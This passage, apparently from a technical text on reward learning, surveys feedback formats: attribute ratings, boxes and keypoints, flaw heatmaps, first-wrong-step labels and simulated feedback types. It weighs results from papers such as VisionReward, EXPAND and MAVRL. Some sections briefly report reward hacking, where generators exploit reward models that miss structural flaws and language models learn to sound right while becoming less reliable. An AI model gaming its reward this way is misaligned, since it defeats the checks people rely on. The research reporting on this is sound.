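Annotators looked at one picture or video at a time and chose a level for each aspect, so these labels are ratings, like those in the HelpSteer datasets of chatbot answers. An earlier version of the paper, *VisionReward* (2024), lists all the levels. Clarity, for example, has five, from completely blurry to very clear. Software converts the chosen level into answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the image is very clear, is clear, avoids being blurry, and avoids being completely blurry. An image rated "clear" gets one no and three yeses. The full checklist has 61 questions for images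 and 64 for videos.

This is expensive. The dataset covers 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, and a specialist company trained the annotators using more than ten examples for each judgment. Xu and colleagues count 5 million yes-or-no answers, but the annotators made about 1.5 million decisions because they made one choice per aspect. Most pictures are ordinary in most respects, so the researchers balanced the yeses and noes before training and used only about 187,000 answers.

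A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, learns to answer the questions. The reward is a weighted count of its yeses:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 otherwise. The weights come from pairs of pictures for which people chose an overall favourite. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with only the weights left to learn. Suppose one picture gets a yes for clarity, with a weight of 0.8, and another gets yeses for correct hands (0.5) and a beautiful background (0.1). Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so the model predicts that 55% of people prefer the first.

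With so few numbers to learn, a small set of comparisons can give nearly the same accuracy as a much larger one. On one image test, accuracy was 77.6% with 200 pairs and 81.3% with 4,000, with no further gain at 8,000.

The weights are simple to read but can be misleading. Some came out negative, even though a yes to any question tends to go with higher preference. The answers overlap, since a very clear image is also clear, and the regression can give overlapping questions odd weights. Xu and colleagues reset negative weights to zero at each round of fitting, so a weight of zero may mean that a related question already covers the same quality rather than that people are indifferent to it.

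The next table compares VisionReward's accuracy at predicting human preferences with that of the best competing model on each test. The last three rows leave out pairs that people judged equal.

| Test | VisionReward | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, images | 81.7% | 83.5% (MPS) |
| MonetBench, images | 59.5% | 57.6% (PickScore) |
| GenAI-Bench, videos of about two seconds | 74.4% | 75.4% (PickScore) |
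| MonetBench, six-second videos | 72.1% | 62.5% (HPSv2) |

PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on overall preferences between images. On three of the four tests, the long checklist is within about two points of the best competitor. Its clear advantage is on longer videos. Image models score single frames and miss the motion, so some of that advantage probably comes from processing the whole video, though VideoScore, an older model that also does this, scored only 54.9%. But Xu and colleagues built MonetBench themselves, using the same three video generators that had supplied most of VisionReward's training videos. Accuracy on GenAI-Bench, which other researchers built, rose as the checklist got longer, and this is better evidence for splitting up quality.

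Separate scores also help when training a generator with a reward model. Xu and colleagues used a video generator to make several videos per prompt, picked pairs by total score, and trained the generator on those pairs with DPO. In 28% of the pairs, the winner was worse on at least one of the nine broad dimensions that group the aspects. After training, objects kept their shape better (the score rose from 0.653 to 0.741), but the videos contained less motion (0.053 to 0.034) and followed the prompt less closely (1.733 to 1.697). The total score still rose from 4.303 to 4.515, so it would not have revealed either decline on its own.

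They then kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good on every dimension. The prompt score rose to 1.766 and the total to 4.573, while motion recovered only to 0.042, still below where it started. All these scores came from VisionReward itself, but in a separate human comparison, generators trained with it had a 31.6% higher win rate than those trained with VideoScore. The stricter rule makes the weights between dimensions matter less, because the winner of each pair is no worse on any dimension. It also excludes examples of trade-offs that people would accept, such as a slightly less stable shape in exchange for a livelier scene.

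## Visual marks and keypoints: labelling where and when

Attribute labels split an overall judgment by quality, while marks split it by place or time. A box shows which part of a picture matters, and a keypoint shows which moment of a run matters. In Uni-RLHF, neither mark records whether that part or moment is good or bad, and both formats are used to train an extra input for the policy instead of a reward model. Other researchers have collected marks that do record this, such as points on the malformed parts of a generated picture or a label on the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, and those marks can train a reward model.

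### Boxes on a game screen

Uni-RLHF's saliency predictor learns from the boxes that annotators leave in place. Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to pass its saliency map to the policy. The policy can receive the map as an extra channel, or it can receive the image multiplied by the map, which darkens the areas the predictor scores as irrelevant.

They tested neither, but they took the design from *ViSaRL*, which Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) did test. An annotator clicked on the relevant parts of an image, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper. Software turned the clicks into a map with a soft round spot at each one, and a saliency network learned to produce similar maps for new images. A simulated robot arm then learned four tasks from camera images and the simulator's own reward. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs, for a standard image network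 with different inputs.

| Input | Reach | Open drawer | Open faucet | Open door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40% | 18% | 82% | 42% | 46% |
| Saliency map only | 4% | 4% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Image multiplied by map | 38% | 10% | 72% | 22% | 36% |
| Image with map as extra channel | 52% | 48% | 86% | 48% | 58% |

The extra channel helped, but multiplying the image by the map did worse than using no human marks. More than half of the extra channel's gain came from the drawer, where the image-only result varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 25 points).

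Liang and colleagues also tried a transformer that first learned to fill in hidden patches of images and saliency maps. Its average success rate rose from 48% with images alone to 57% when it used saliency only in this first stage, and to 65% when it also received the maps while learning the task. The 65% may be too low, because the four task results printed above it average 71%. Replacing saliency with depth or surface angles didn't help, so merely adding a channel doesn't explain the benefit.

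On a real robot arm, policies that imitated ten demonstrations per task succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts with saliency maps and 14 of 40 without. The annotator had marked only ten frames per task. In simulation, a predictor trained on five marked frames produced maps that looked much like those from one trained on 30.

People's marks contain information that an off-the-shelf saliency model lacks. When Liang and colleagues applied a saliency model trained on about 10,500 ordinary photographs, it consistently picked out the robot arm, the most prominent object, but missed the drawer handle. However, the simulator provides the positions of the handle and gripper, so a script could mark them, and the study didn't compare human clicks with scripted marks.

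### Boxes that explain a rating

Boxes can also explain a judgment. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXPAND, a method in which a trainer watches a recent run, labels individual actions good or bad, and boxes the objects that matter for the decision. A tracker follows the boxed objects from frame to frame, so the trainer mostly just corrects the tracker's mistakes. The trainer gives this feedback live, between rounds of training.

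The agent's network estimates the future reward of each possible action, its Q-value, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest one. Suppose the Q-values are 2.0 for moving left and 1.5 for moving right. If the trainer labels moving right as good, the loss is the gap of 0.5, which training shrinks until right's Q-value is at least as high as left's. If the trainer labels moving left as bad, the loss is 2.0 − (1.5 − 0.05) = 0.55, and training lowers left's Q-value until it is at least 0.05 below that of the next best action.

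Software makes five copies of the frame, each with everything outside the boxes blurred to a different degree. The good or bad label applies to the copies too, and an additional loss penalises any change in the Q-values between the original and a blurred copy. This trains the network not to base its decisions on the regions outside the boxes. The paper's formula inverts the mask and would blur the boxes themselves, but the text and the example picture make clear that the blur belongs outside them. Unlike Uni-RLHF's policy, the trained agent needs no saliency predictor.

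Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games. Scripts supplied both the labels and the boxes. On the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35% less experience than methods that used only the good and bad labels. On Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes made no clear difference. Blurring whole frames or cropping them at random didn't help on any of the games, so the benefit came from knowing which parts to blur.

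The same boxes were much less useful in two other methods. One trained a network to predict the boxes and used its output to mask the image, much like the multiplication that failed in ViSaRL. This helped on Pong but hurt on the more complex games. The other penalised the agent whenever its attention differed from the boxes, and the agent failed to learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching a person's attention conflicts with earning reward.

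Three graduate students also took part in a small study on Enduro, a racing game. In 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes or 2,405 without, and the agents trained with boxes did clearly better. Software is much of the reason the boxes took little extra effort. One keypress applies to all the frames shown from 2 to 0.2 seconds earlier, which presumably explains how people produced more than one label per second.

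### Keypoints in a maze

Uni-RLHF's only keypoint experiment used two mazes in which an agent has to reach a target and stay there. The annotators watched recorded runs and marked turns and other key movements, or skipped a clip if nothing in it seemed useful. (The general instructions also told them to look for the appearance of a person and for camera switches, neither of which happens in these mazes.)

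The predictor g takes the current state and learns to output the closest marked one. The paper gives its loss as

loss = −Σ ‖g(sₜ) − s_key‖,

where sₜ is the state at step t, s_key is the closest marked state, and the double bars denote the distance between the two. The minus sign must be a mistake. Suppose the marked position is (3, 4) and the predictor outputs (0, 0). The distance is 5, so the loss is −5. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0, which is higher, and a prediction of (−3, −4) would have a loss of −10. Training on this formula would therefore push predictions as far as possible from the marks. Without the minus sign, it does what Yuan and colleagues describe, and their results suggest that their code did too.

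If "closest" means closest in time, the subgoal can point backwards. For example, if an annotator marks turns at steps 40 and 100, then between steps 40 and 70 the subgoal is a turn the agent has already made. Aiming for the next marked state would fix this, but not a second problem, which is that runs through the same junction may go on to different turns. If half go left and half go right, every point on the straight line between the two turns has the same average loss, so the predictor may output a position inside a wall.

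The policy, trained with TD3BC, receives the predicted state along with its own state. The next table gives Yuan and colleagues' scores and standard deviations, followed by results without keypoints from *CORL*, a library of offline algorithms (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022).

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 97.1 ± 25.4 |
| TD3BC with keypoints | 131.7 ± 33.3 | 150.6 ± 60.2 |
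| TD3BC, best policy at any point in training | 150.9 | 197.6 |
| ReBRAC | 105.1 ± 31.7 | 78.3 ± 61.8 |
| AWAC | 84.6 ± 35.5 | 215.5 ± 3.1 |

Keypoints more than doubled the score on the medium maze and raised it by about half on the large one. But Yuan and colleagues trained only three policies per maze, and the scores vary a lot. Their TD3BC baseline has the same scores and standard deviations as the one in CORL, which averages four runs, so they probably took it from there. If so, the improvement is about 2.7 times its standard error on the medium maze and 1.4 times on the large one. With so few runs, the medium-maze result is borderline evidence, and the large-maze result could easily be chance.

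Other results from Tarasov and colleagues also make the gains less impressive. At its best point in training, plain TD3BC had a better policy than keypoints produced, though finding that point requires knowing the true score. AWAC, another offline algorithm, did far better on the large maze without human labels. On the medium maze, however, the keypoint score beats the final score of every algorithm in CORL's table.

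The experiment also lacks a comparison with automatic subgoals. A script could find turns from changes in the agent's direction, or use the state 50 steps ahead in each recording as the subgoal. If either worked as well, the benefit would come from giving the policy a nearby subgoal rather than from the annotators' knowledge. The mazes already reward the agent for reaching the target, so it didn't have to learn what to achieve from the labels. The Preference Transformer, by contrast, uses ordinary comparisons to train a reward model that learns how much each moment counts.

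### Marking flaws in generated images

A mark can train a reward model if it also records whether something is good or bad. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected such marks on 18,000 images, mostly generated by versions of Stable Diffusion. Annotators clicked on parts of each image that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and on parts that didn't match the prompt. They also clicked on words in the prompt that were missing from the image or shown incorrectly, and rated the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

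Each click marks a disk whose radius is a twentieth of the image's height, so a few clicks can cover a flaw. Three people annotated each image, and software averaged their marks into a heatmap. If two of the three marked the same hand, its pixels have a value of 0.67. A network learned to predict the heatmaps and ratings using a squared-error loss, and the wrong words using a cross-entropy loss.

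On unseen images, its plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings. PickScore, which learned from people's overall choices between images, had a correlation of 0.01. PickScore was bound to do worse because it never trained on plausibility ratings, but a correlation near zero suggests that overall preferences contain little information about malformed details. A simpler network that did train on the ratings reached 0.50. It also differed in design, so this comparison can't show whether learning the locations of flaws improved the plausibility scores.

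Liang, He and colleagues used the predictions in three ways. First, they had Muse, a different image generator, make eight images for each of about 12,500 prompts, and trained it further on the ones the reward model scored as most plausible, without using the heatmaps. Six people then compared images from the new and old versions for 100 new prompts. They preferred the new version 52% of the time and the old one 17%, and saw little difference in the rest. Second, the researchers used the predicted aesthetic score to steer another generator, Latent Diffusion, while it produced an image. Third, they repaired images by using the heatmaps to mask the flawed region, having Muse redraw it several times, and keeping the version the reward model scored as most plausible. The only evidence they give for the second and third uses is a few example pictures.

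They left the use of heatmaps as a reward to future work, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) took it up in *ImageDoctor*. The ImageDoctor model was trained on the same 18,000 images. It draws boxes around likely flaws, writes an analysis, and then gives scores and heatmaps. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for the previous best model.

ImageDoctor's reward shows how a localised mark helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an output earned its reward. In a standard method, a generator makes several images for one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four images score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the best one has a malformed hand. That image is 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so training reinforces all of it, including the hand.

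Guo and colleagues use the heatmaps to add a separate reward for each pixel, and compare the images pixel by pixel. If the hand's pixels lose 0.5 points, their total falls from 0.8 to 0.3. That is about 1.3 standard deviations below the group's average at that spot, so training now discourages the hand while still reinforcing the rest of the picture. The comparison is crude, since the same spot may show a hand in one image and sky in another. Even so, Guo and colleagues report the best results with this combined reward, and a 10% improvement over reward models that give a single score.

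*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirmed that single scores miss such flaws. None of the widely used reward models it examined, which covered aesthetics, human preference and match to the prompt, penalised structural flaws, so generators trained on them kept producing such flaws. Adding a reward model for structural flaws consistently reduced them. *RPO* (2025) instead uses a language model to turn the heatmap of mismatches into short editing instructions, such as changing a red dog to yellow.

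More precise marks take more effort. For *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), a dataset for detecting AI-generated images, 12 annotators outlined 18,202 flaws pixel by pixel and sorted them into seven categories. This took so much work that they covered only 3,337 images and left another 48,663 unlabelled. *AGIDefect-4K* (2026) includes both the locations of defects and explanations of them.

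### Marking the first wrong step

When a language model solves a problem in steps, the final answer shows only whether the whole solution worked. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7, training on the final answer also discourages the six good steps before it. A process reward model scores each step instead. The best-known human data for this is PRM800K. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes how people judged whether individual steps in PRM800K were correct, and models learned to classify each step as valid or invalid.

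A single mark per solution can be enough. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training on the position of the first wrong step. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities that each step is correct given the steps before it, the probability that the first error comes at step j is

P(j) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cⱼ₋₁ × (1 − cⱼ).

Suppose the probabilities for four steps are 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80, and the annotator marks step 3. Then P(3) = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.60, and the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Step 4 does not affect the loss because its status is unclear. For example, if step 3 claims that 7 × 8 is 54 and step 4 correctly adds 10 to get 64, people can reasonably disagree about whether step 4 is right.

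Like a keypoint, this label is a position in a sequence. It can train a reward model because it is understood to mark the first wrong step.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns step scores into rewards by taking the logarithm of each step's probability of being correct. A step with a probability of 0.95 gets −0.05, and one with 0.30 gets −1.20. Because every step lowers the total, adding up the rewards can favour a short solution that probably contains an error. A four-step solution with three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.30 gets −1.36, which is higher than the −1.54 for a 30-step solution with 0.95 at every step.

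Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers now generate them automatically. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which estimates a step's value from final answers. A language model completes the solution from that step several times, and the score is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly treats this score as the chance that the final answer will be right given everything so far, which is different from whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step can score well if the model usually notices and fixes it, while a valid step that leads to a dead end can score badly.

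This probably explains why, in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), such estimates correlated poorly with human step labels, regardless of the model's capability or the number of attempts. More attempts give a more precise estimate of the chance of success, but the human annotators weren't judging that chance. Letting the reward model gradually correct its own training labels raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by up to 27 percentage points.

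*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and uses no step labels. The reward model writes a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, but training rewards only the overall verdict. The hope is that a model has to check the steps properly to judge the outcome well. Step labels have also spread beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a process reward model for writing software tests. The model classified 77% of human-checked steps correctly. Judging from the paper's precision and recall, always giving the more common label would have scored about 57%.

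### When the mark misses the cause

Annotators mark what looks important to them, and they can be wrong about what the agent needs. In Yuan and colleagues' example frame, the annotator removes the boxes around the ladders as distractions. The objects in the frame match Montezuma's Revenge, where the character has to climb ladders to progress. For that game, Guan and colleagues' script marks ladders as relevant whenever the character is in the right place to use them.

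The harm from such a mistake depends on how the method uses the marks. EXPAND would blur the ladders and train the agent to act the same whether or not it can see them. Multiplying the image by a saliency map would darken them. Adding the marks as an extra channel leaves the ladders visible in the original image, so the agent can still learn from its reward that they matter. In all three cases, an unnecessary box does less damage than a missing one because it only leaves a distraction in view, so it is safer for annotators to keep a box when in doubt. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested deliberately wrong marks.

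Marks in time have a similar weakness, because people notice an effect more easily than its cause. A viewer might mark the moment a walker stumbles, when the mistake was a badly placed foot half a second earlier. The mark then points the reward model to the wrong steps. A comparison of whole clips doesn't locate the mistake, but the reward model can still learn where it is from many examples.

Some errors have no location in the image. If a prompt asks for a cat and a dog and the picture has no dog, it isn't clear where an annotator should click. Liang, He and colleagues give this as one reason their model was much worse at locating mismatches with the prompt (a correlation of 0.21 with people's marks) than implausible details (0.56). Clicking on the word "dog" in the prompt records the problem better than clicking anywhere on the image.

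In reasoning, the first wrong step may come long after the decision that made the solution fail. A student can choose a method that cannot solve the problem, apply it correctly for nine steps and make an arithmetic error at the tenth. Human labellers judging correctness would approve the first nine steps, while an estimate of the chance of success would fall as soon as the student chose the method. Human labels can also contain errors that the language model learns to exploit during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model has learned to favour steps that merely look valid, the language model may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable.

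## Six simulated feedback types tested on the same tasks

Most experiments on feedback formats test one format or compare two. Metz and colleagues tested six on the same ten tasks, with the same number of labels for each format. Comparisons, the usual format, had no general advantage. However, software computed every label from a known reward or an expert policy, and the best-performing format contained information that a human annotator could hardly provide.

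### How software made the labels

The tasks were controlling six simulated robots (including the walker), sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm, and driving in three scenarios. For each task, the researchers trained expert policies and saved snapshots during training, so the recorded behavior ranged from clumsy to skilled. They cut the recordings into 10,000 segments of at most 50 steps and computed the labels as follows.

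| Type | How software makes the label | What the reward model learns from | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of returns into ten equal bands and gives the segment its band number | A segment and a number from 1 to 10 | Squared error |
| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher return and skips near-ties | A better and a worse segment | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | Runs the expert policies from a saved state and keeps the best result | The expert's segment as better than random behaviour | Cross-entropy |
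| Correction | Does the same, starting where a recorded segment started | The expert's segment as better than the recorded one | Cross-entropy |
| Description | Groups similar steps into 10,000 clusters and averages the states, actions and true rewards in each | An average step and its average reward | Squared error |
| Comparison of descriptions | Prefers the cluster with the higher average reward | A better and a worse average step | Cross-entropy |

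If returns run from 0 to 200, for example, each rating covers 20 points, and a segment with a return of 130 gets a 7. Two segments count as a near-tie if their returns differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of all returns.

Demonstrations and corrections use the same expert segments and differ only in what those segments are compared with. Metz and colleagues chose random behaviour as the comparison for demonstrations because it worked better than other kinds of poor behaviour. But a reward model can distinguish expert movement from random movement without learning much about what separates good walking from mediocre.

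The researchers repeated the whole procedure with five separately generated datasets per task, training a reward model on each and then a policy from scratch on that model's rewards. The labels were collected offline, but the policies could try out new behaviour in the simulator, unlike the offline policies in Yuan and colleagues' study.

### Which types worked best

With error-free labels, some feedback types produced policies that matched the experts on three tasks. On other tasks, such as Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, every type did clearly worse than the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best policies, but demonstrations did best on Swimmer. At least one other type matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks.

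Ranking the feedback types by the correlation between learned and true rewards would have given a different order. The correlation was high for most types on the robot tasks but much lower for demonstrations and corrections, whose labels depend on what the experts do. The results on Ant and Humanoid showed that correlation was a poor predictor of policy quality.

Demonstrations and corrections also depend on how good the experts are. Five training runs on the walker produced experts that scored between 3,098 and 5,860, and the researchers kept the best four. Ratings, comparisons and descriptions came from the true reward, so imperfect experts couldn't make those labels wrong.

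The ranking also depends on the design of the reward model. In early tests on a running robot called HalfCheetah, Metz and colleagues replaced each network with a group of networks and averaged their predictions. Comparisons and descriptions then did as well as the true reward, while ratings, demonstrations and corrections got worse.

When the researchers reduced the number of labels below 10,000, performance fell less with comparisons than with ratings or descriptions. This test may be unfair to descriptions, because software formed the clusters from the full dataset and then discarded some, instead of forming fewer, broader clusters. Even so, the main ranking may not apply to smaller human projects such as Uni-RLHF.

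### Adding errors to the labels

To imitate human error, the researchers added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, cut off at the ends of the allowed range. A single setting controlled the noise for all six types. At a setting of 0.5, the noise added to a 1-to-10 rating had a standard deviation of 5 points before the cut-off. For comparisons, software added noise to each segment's return and labeled the segment with the higher result as preferred, so preferences between segments with close returns were the most likely to flip.

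As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. The correlation changed less for demonstrations, but it started lower. Policies were often surprisingly robust even when the reward model was much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise reduced the influence of nearly equal pairs on the reward model.

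These results show how each feedback type responds to a particular artificial error. For demonstrations, Metz and colleagues randomly shifted the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulator, which can produce movements that no robot could perform. A clumsy person's demonstration would be poor but physically possible. They acknowledge this, and note that their scheme may underestimate errors in comparisons because people sometimes misclick on obvious pairs.

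### What people could supply

Descriptions come close to giving the reward model the true reward. With up to 500,000 recorded steps in 10,000 clusters, each description averages about 50 similar steps. The reward model learns that a particular combination of joint positions, speeds and motor commands is worth, say, 3.2 points, so it doesn't have to work out which steps made a 50-step segment good. That is the main difficulty with ratings and ordinary comparisons.

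Comparisons of descriptions also did well, although they record only which of two average steps is better. This suggests that much of the advantage came from judging single steps instead of whole segments, and that exact numbers mattered less.

People would find it hard to give either kind of label. The average of 50 poses may be a pose that the robot never took, and a still picture doesn't show speed or the force applied to a joint. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice, though they point to earlier work in which people judged clusters of states. Their result also can't be applied to Uni-RLHF's attribute labels, which compare whole clips.

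The simulated ratings have a different advantage over human ones, because their levels are evenly spaced, as squared error assumes. Kharyal and colleagues found that their eight participants often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, whereas a simulated rater would give similar ones. Some of this variation was probably error, but some may reflect qualities that the true reward leaves out, which Gaussian noise can't represent.

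Giving each type 10,000 labels also leaves out differences in the time and effort people need to provide them. White and colleagues' participants gave ratings faster than comparisons, and most people couldn't demonstrate how to control a simulated walker's joints. On the project's web page, Metz and colleagues name real human feedback as the next step.

### A separate noise level for each type

A developer choosing a format needs to know how often people make errors with it and how much harm those errors do. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimated the error rate from data, using the reward-rational choice formula, in which β describes how reliably a person picks the better option. Researchers often set β to 1 for every type of feedback.

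Ghosal and colleagues instead gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the β that made that feedback most likely. If one clip is worth a point more than another and people choose it 73% of the time, β is 1. At 90%, β is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and at 55% it is only 0.2.

In simulated grid worlds, setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person mistakenly chooses a clip that is worth 2 points less under the true reward. With β = 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 12%, so the mistake counts only moderately against the true reward. With β = 3, the probability falls to 0.25%. A wrong reward function that values the clips equally gives the choice a probability of 50%, so this one mistake favours it over the true reward by about 200 to 1. Setting β too low only makes the system learn less from each correct choice.

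Fitting β can also help when errors are systematic. In one test, simulated people undervalued later rewards and gave too much weight to extreme ones. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is as good as using the true reward and 1 is no better than random. Average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. But fitting β didn't help when simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen next.

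Seven people then gave comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world with slippery controls for demonstrations. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which type of feedback to request, because it could rely less on the unreliable demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations hard on purpose, so this result doesn't show that people are generally worse at demonstrations than at comparisons. The method also requires people to judge by a reward they are given, and they may be more or less reliable when using their own.

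Even when β was the same for all feedback types, the most informative type depended on its value. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable (high β), and less informative when they weren't. An unreliable demonstrator can choose any behaviour, and most choices reveal little, whereas the two options in a comparison can be chosen to make the answer informative.

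When a reward model learns only from comparisons, β often matters less than it did in these results. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a flexible network can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling its rewards. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the scale of their rewards, which prevented this. When one reward model learns from several types of feedback, their β values also determine how much each type counts.

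### Combining several types in one reward

Metz and colleagues avoided this problem by training six separate reward models, rescaling their outputs to a common range, and averaging them. On HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single type. On the walker, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. In their early HalfCheetah tests, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone, while including corrections, the weakest type, usually lowered performance. Choosing which types to combine may therefore matter more than combining as many as possible.

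An older approach trains the reward model first on demonstrations and then on comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that the model may lose information that appeared only in the demonstrations.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model on all the labels at once. Each feedback type has its own formula for the probability of a label given the reward, and training sums the logarithms of these probabilities. Comparisons use the Bradley-Terry formula, while ratings use one with adjustable boundaries between levels. A demonstration is likely if its actions lead to high future reward. A stop, the fourth type, becomes more likely as the agent's recent mistakes accumulate.

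The table gives scores for three grid worlds and a simulated Moon landing. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. The first two columns of scores use all four feedback types with a large set of labels. The last three use a smaller total number of labels, which stays the same however many feedback types it is split between.

| Task | Separate models, averaged | One shared model | Best single type, fixed total | Best pair, fixed total | All four, fixed total |
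|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 54.9 | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 94.1 | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 47.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| Moon landing | 59.9 | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

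The shared model clearly beat averaging. But when the total number of labels was fixed, using all four types was worse than using the best single type on two grids and the Moon landing task, and no better on the other grid. Much of the apparent benefit of combining four types therefore came from having more labels. Some pairs did help, especially demonstrations with ratings, though picking the best of six pairs after the fact exaggerates their advantage. The researchers also used the true reward to decide how to divide the labels among types, which someone with only human feedback couldn't do.

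Combining feedback types can work poorly when the model assumes the wrong noise level for one of them. Baur and colleagues, again using simulated labels, made one type much noisier than the model assumed while the other three stayed accurate. On the cliff and sparse grids, the shared model kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were noisy, but only 38% and 50% when the demonstrations were. These grids had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops but just one demonstration, which the model treated as nearly perfect. Ghosal and colleagues found the same danger of overconfidence.

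### A theorem that favours comparisons

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops. This is compatible with Metz and colleagues' finding that other types often matched or beat comparisons, because the proof assumes unlimited feedback and their experiments used a finite amount.

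The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake. Suppose the features are distance walked and time upright, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. Clip A has feature totals of 3 and 1, and clip B has 1 and 2. If the teacher prefers A, then

3w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁ + 2w₂, so 2w₁ ≥ w₂.

Every answer rules out some weights in this way. Larian and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

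The proof depends on which behaviours each type can compare. A demonstration shows that an optimal run is at least as good as any other from the same start, but it doesn't rank two poor runs. A correction compares two runs with the same start, and a stop compares a halted run with its own continuation. Comparisons can involve any two runs, so with unlimited data they include every inequality that the other types provide. Extra inequalities can shrink the set of possible weights but never enlarge it. The set becomes strictly smaller only if at least one comparison adds an inequality that the other type doesn't already imply, which the theorem assumes.

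The ranking of feedback types changes when there are few labels. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in a small grid world and repeated this 100 times. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every sample size, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more pieces. Corrections and stops were worse. A comparison yields only one inequality, whereas a demonstration yields many because each step shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative.

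Metz and colleagues' loss turns each demonstration into a single comparison with random behaviour. That doesn't provide all of these inequalities, so their experiment doesn't test demonstrations as the theorem defines them. Their comparisons also came from a limited set of recordings, and their rewards came from neural networks instead of a short list of weights. Even if comparisons did leave fewer possible rewards, the resulting policy wouldn't necessarily be better.

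The theorem also leaves out ratings and descriptions, the types that can contain numerical rewards. An exact description gives an equation instead of an inequality. In the example above, if a step with features (1, 1) is worth 5 points and one with features (2, 0) is worth 4, then w₁ must be 2 and w₂ 3. These two descriptions determine both weights, while even unlimited comparisons can't determine their overall size. Given the theorem's reasoning, the strong results for descriptions are to be expected.

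Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. Suppose a household robot should avoid scratching wooden floors, but every recording shows it on carpet. The type of floor is the same in every pair of clips, so comparing them can't reveal how much it matters. Demonstrations, corrections and stops on carpet can't reveal it either, so the robot has to be recorded on other types of floor.

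## The same chatbot answers, rated and ranked

People's ratings can favor one chatbot answer while their pairwise comparisons favor the other. This can't happen when software computes both labels from the same reward without added noise. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowd workers rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and had other workers compare the same answers in pairs. The two formats led to different verdicts on about 60% of the pairs.

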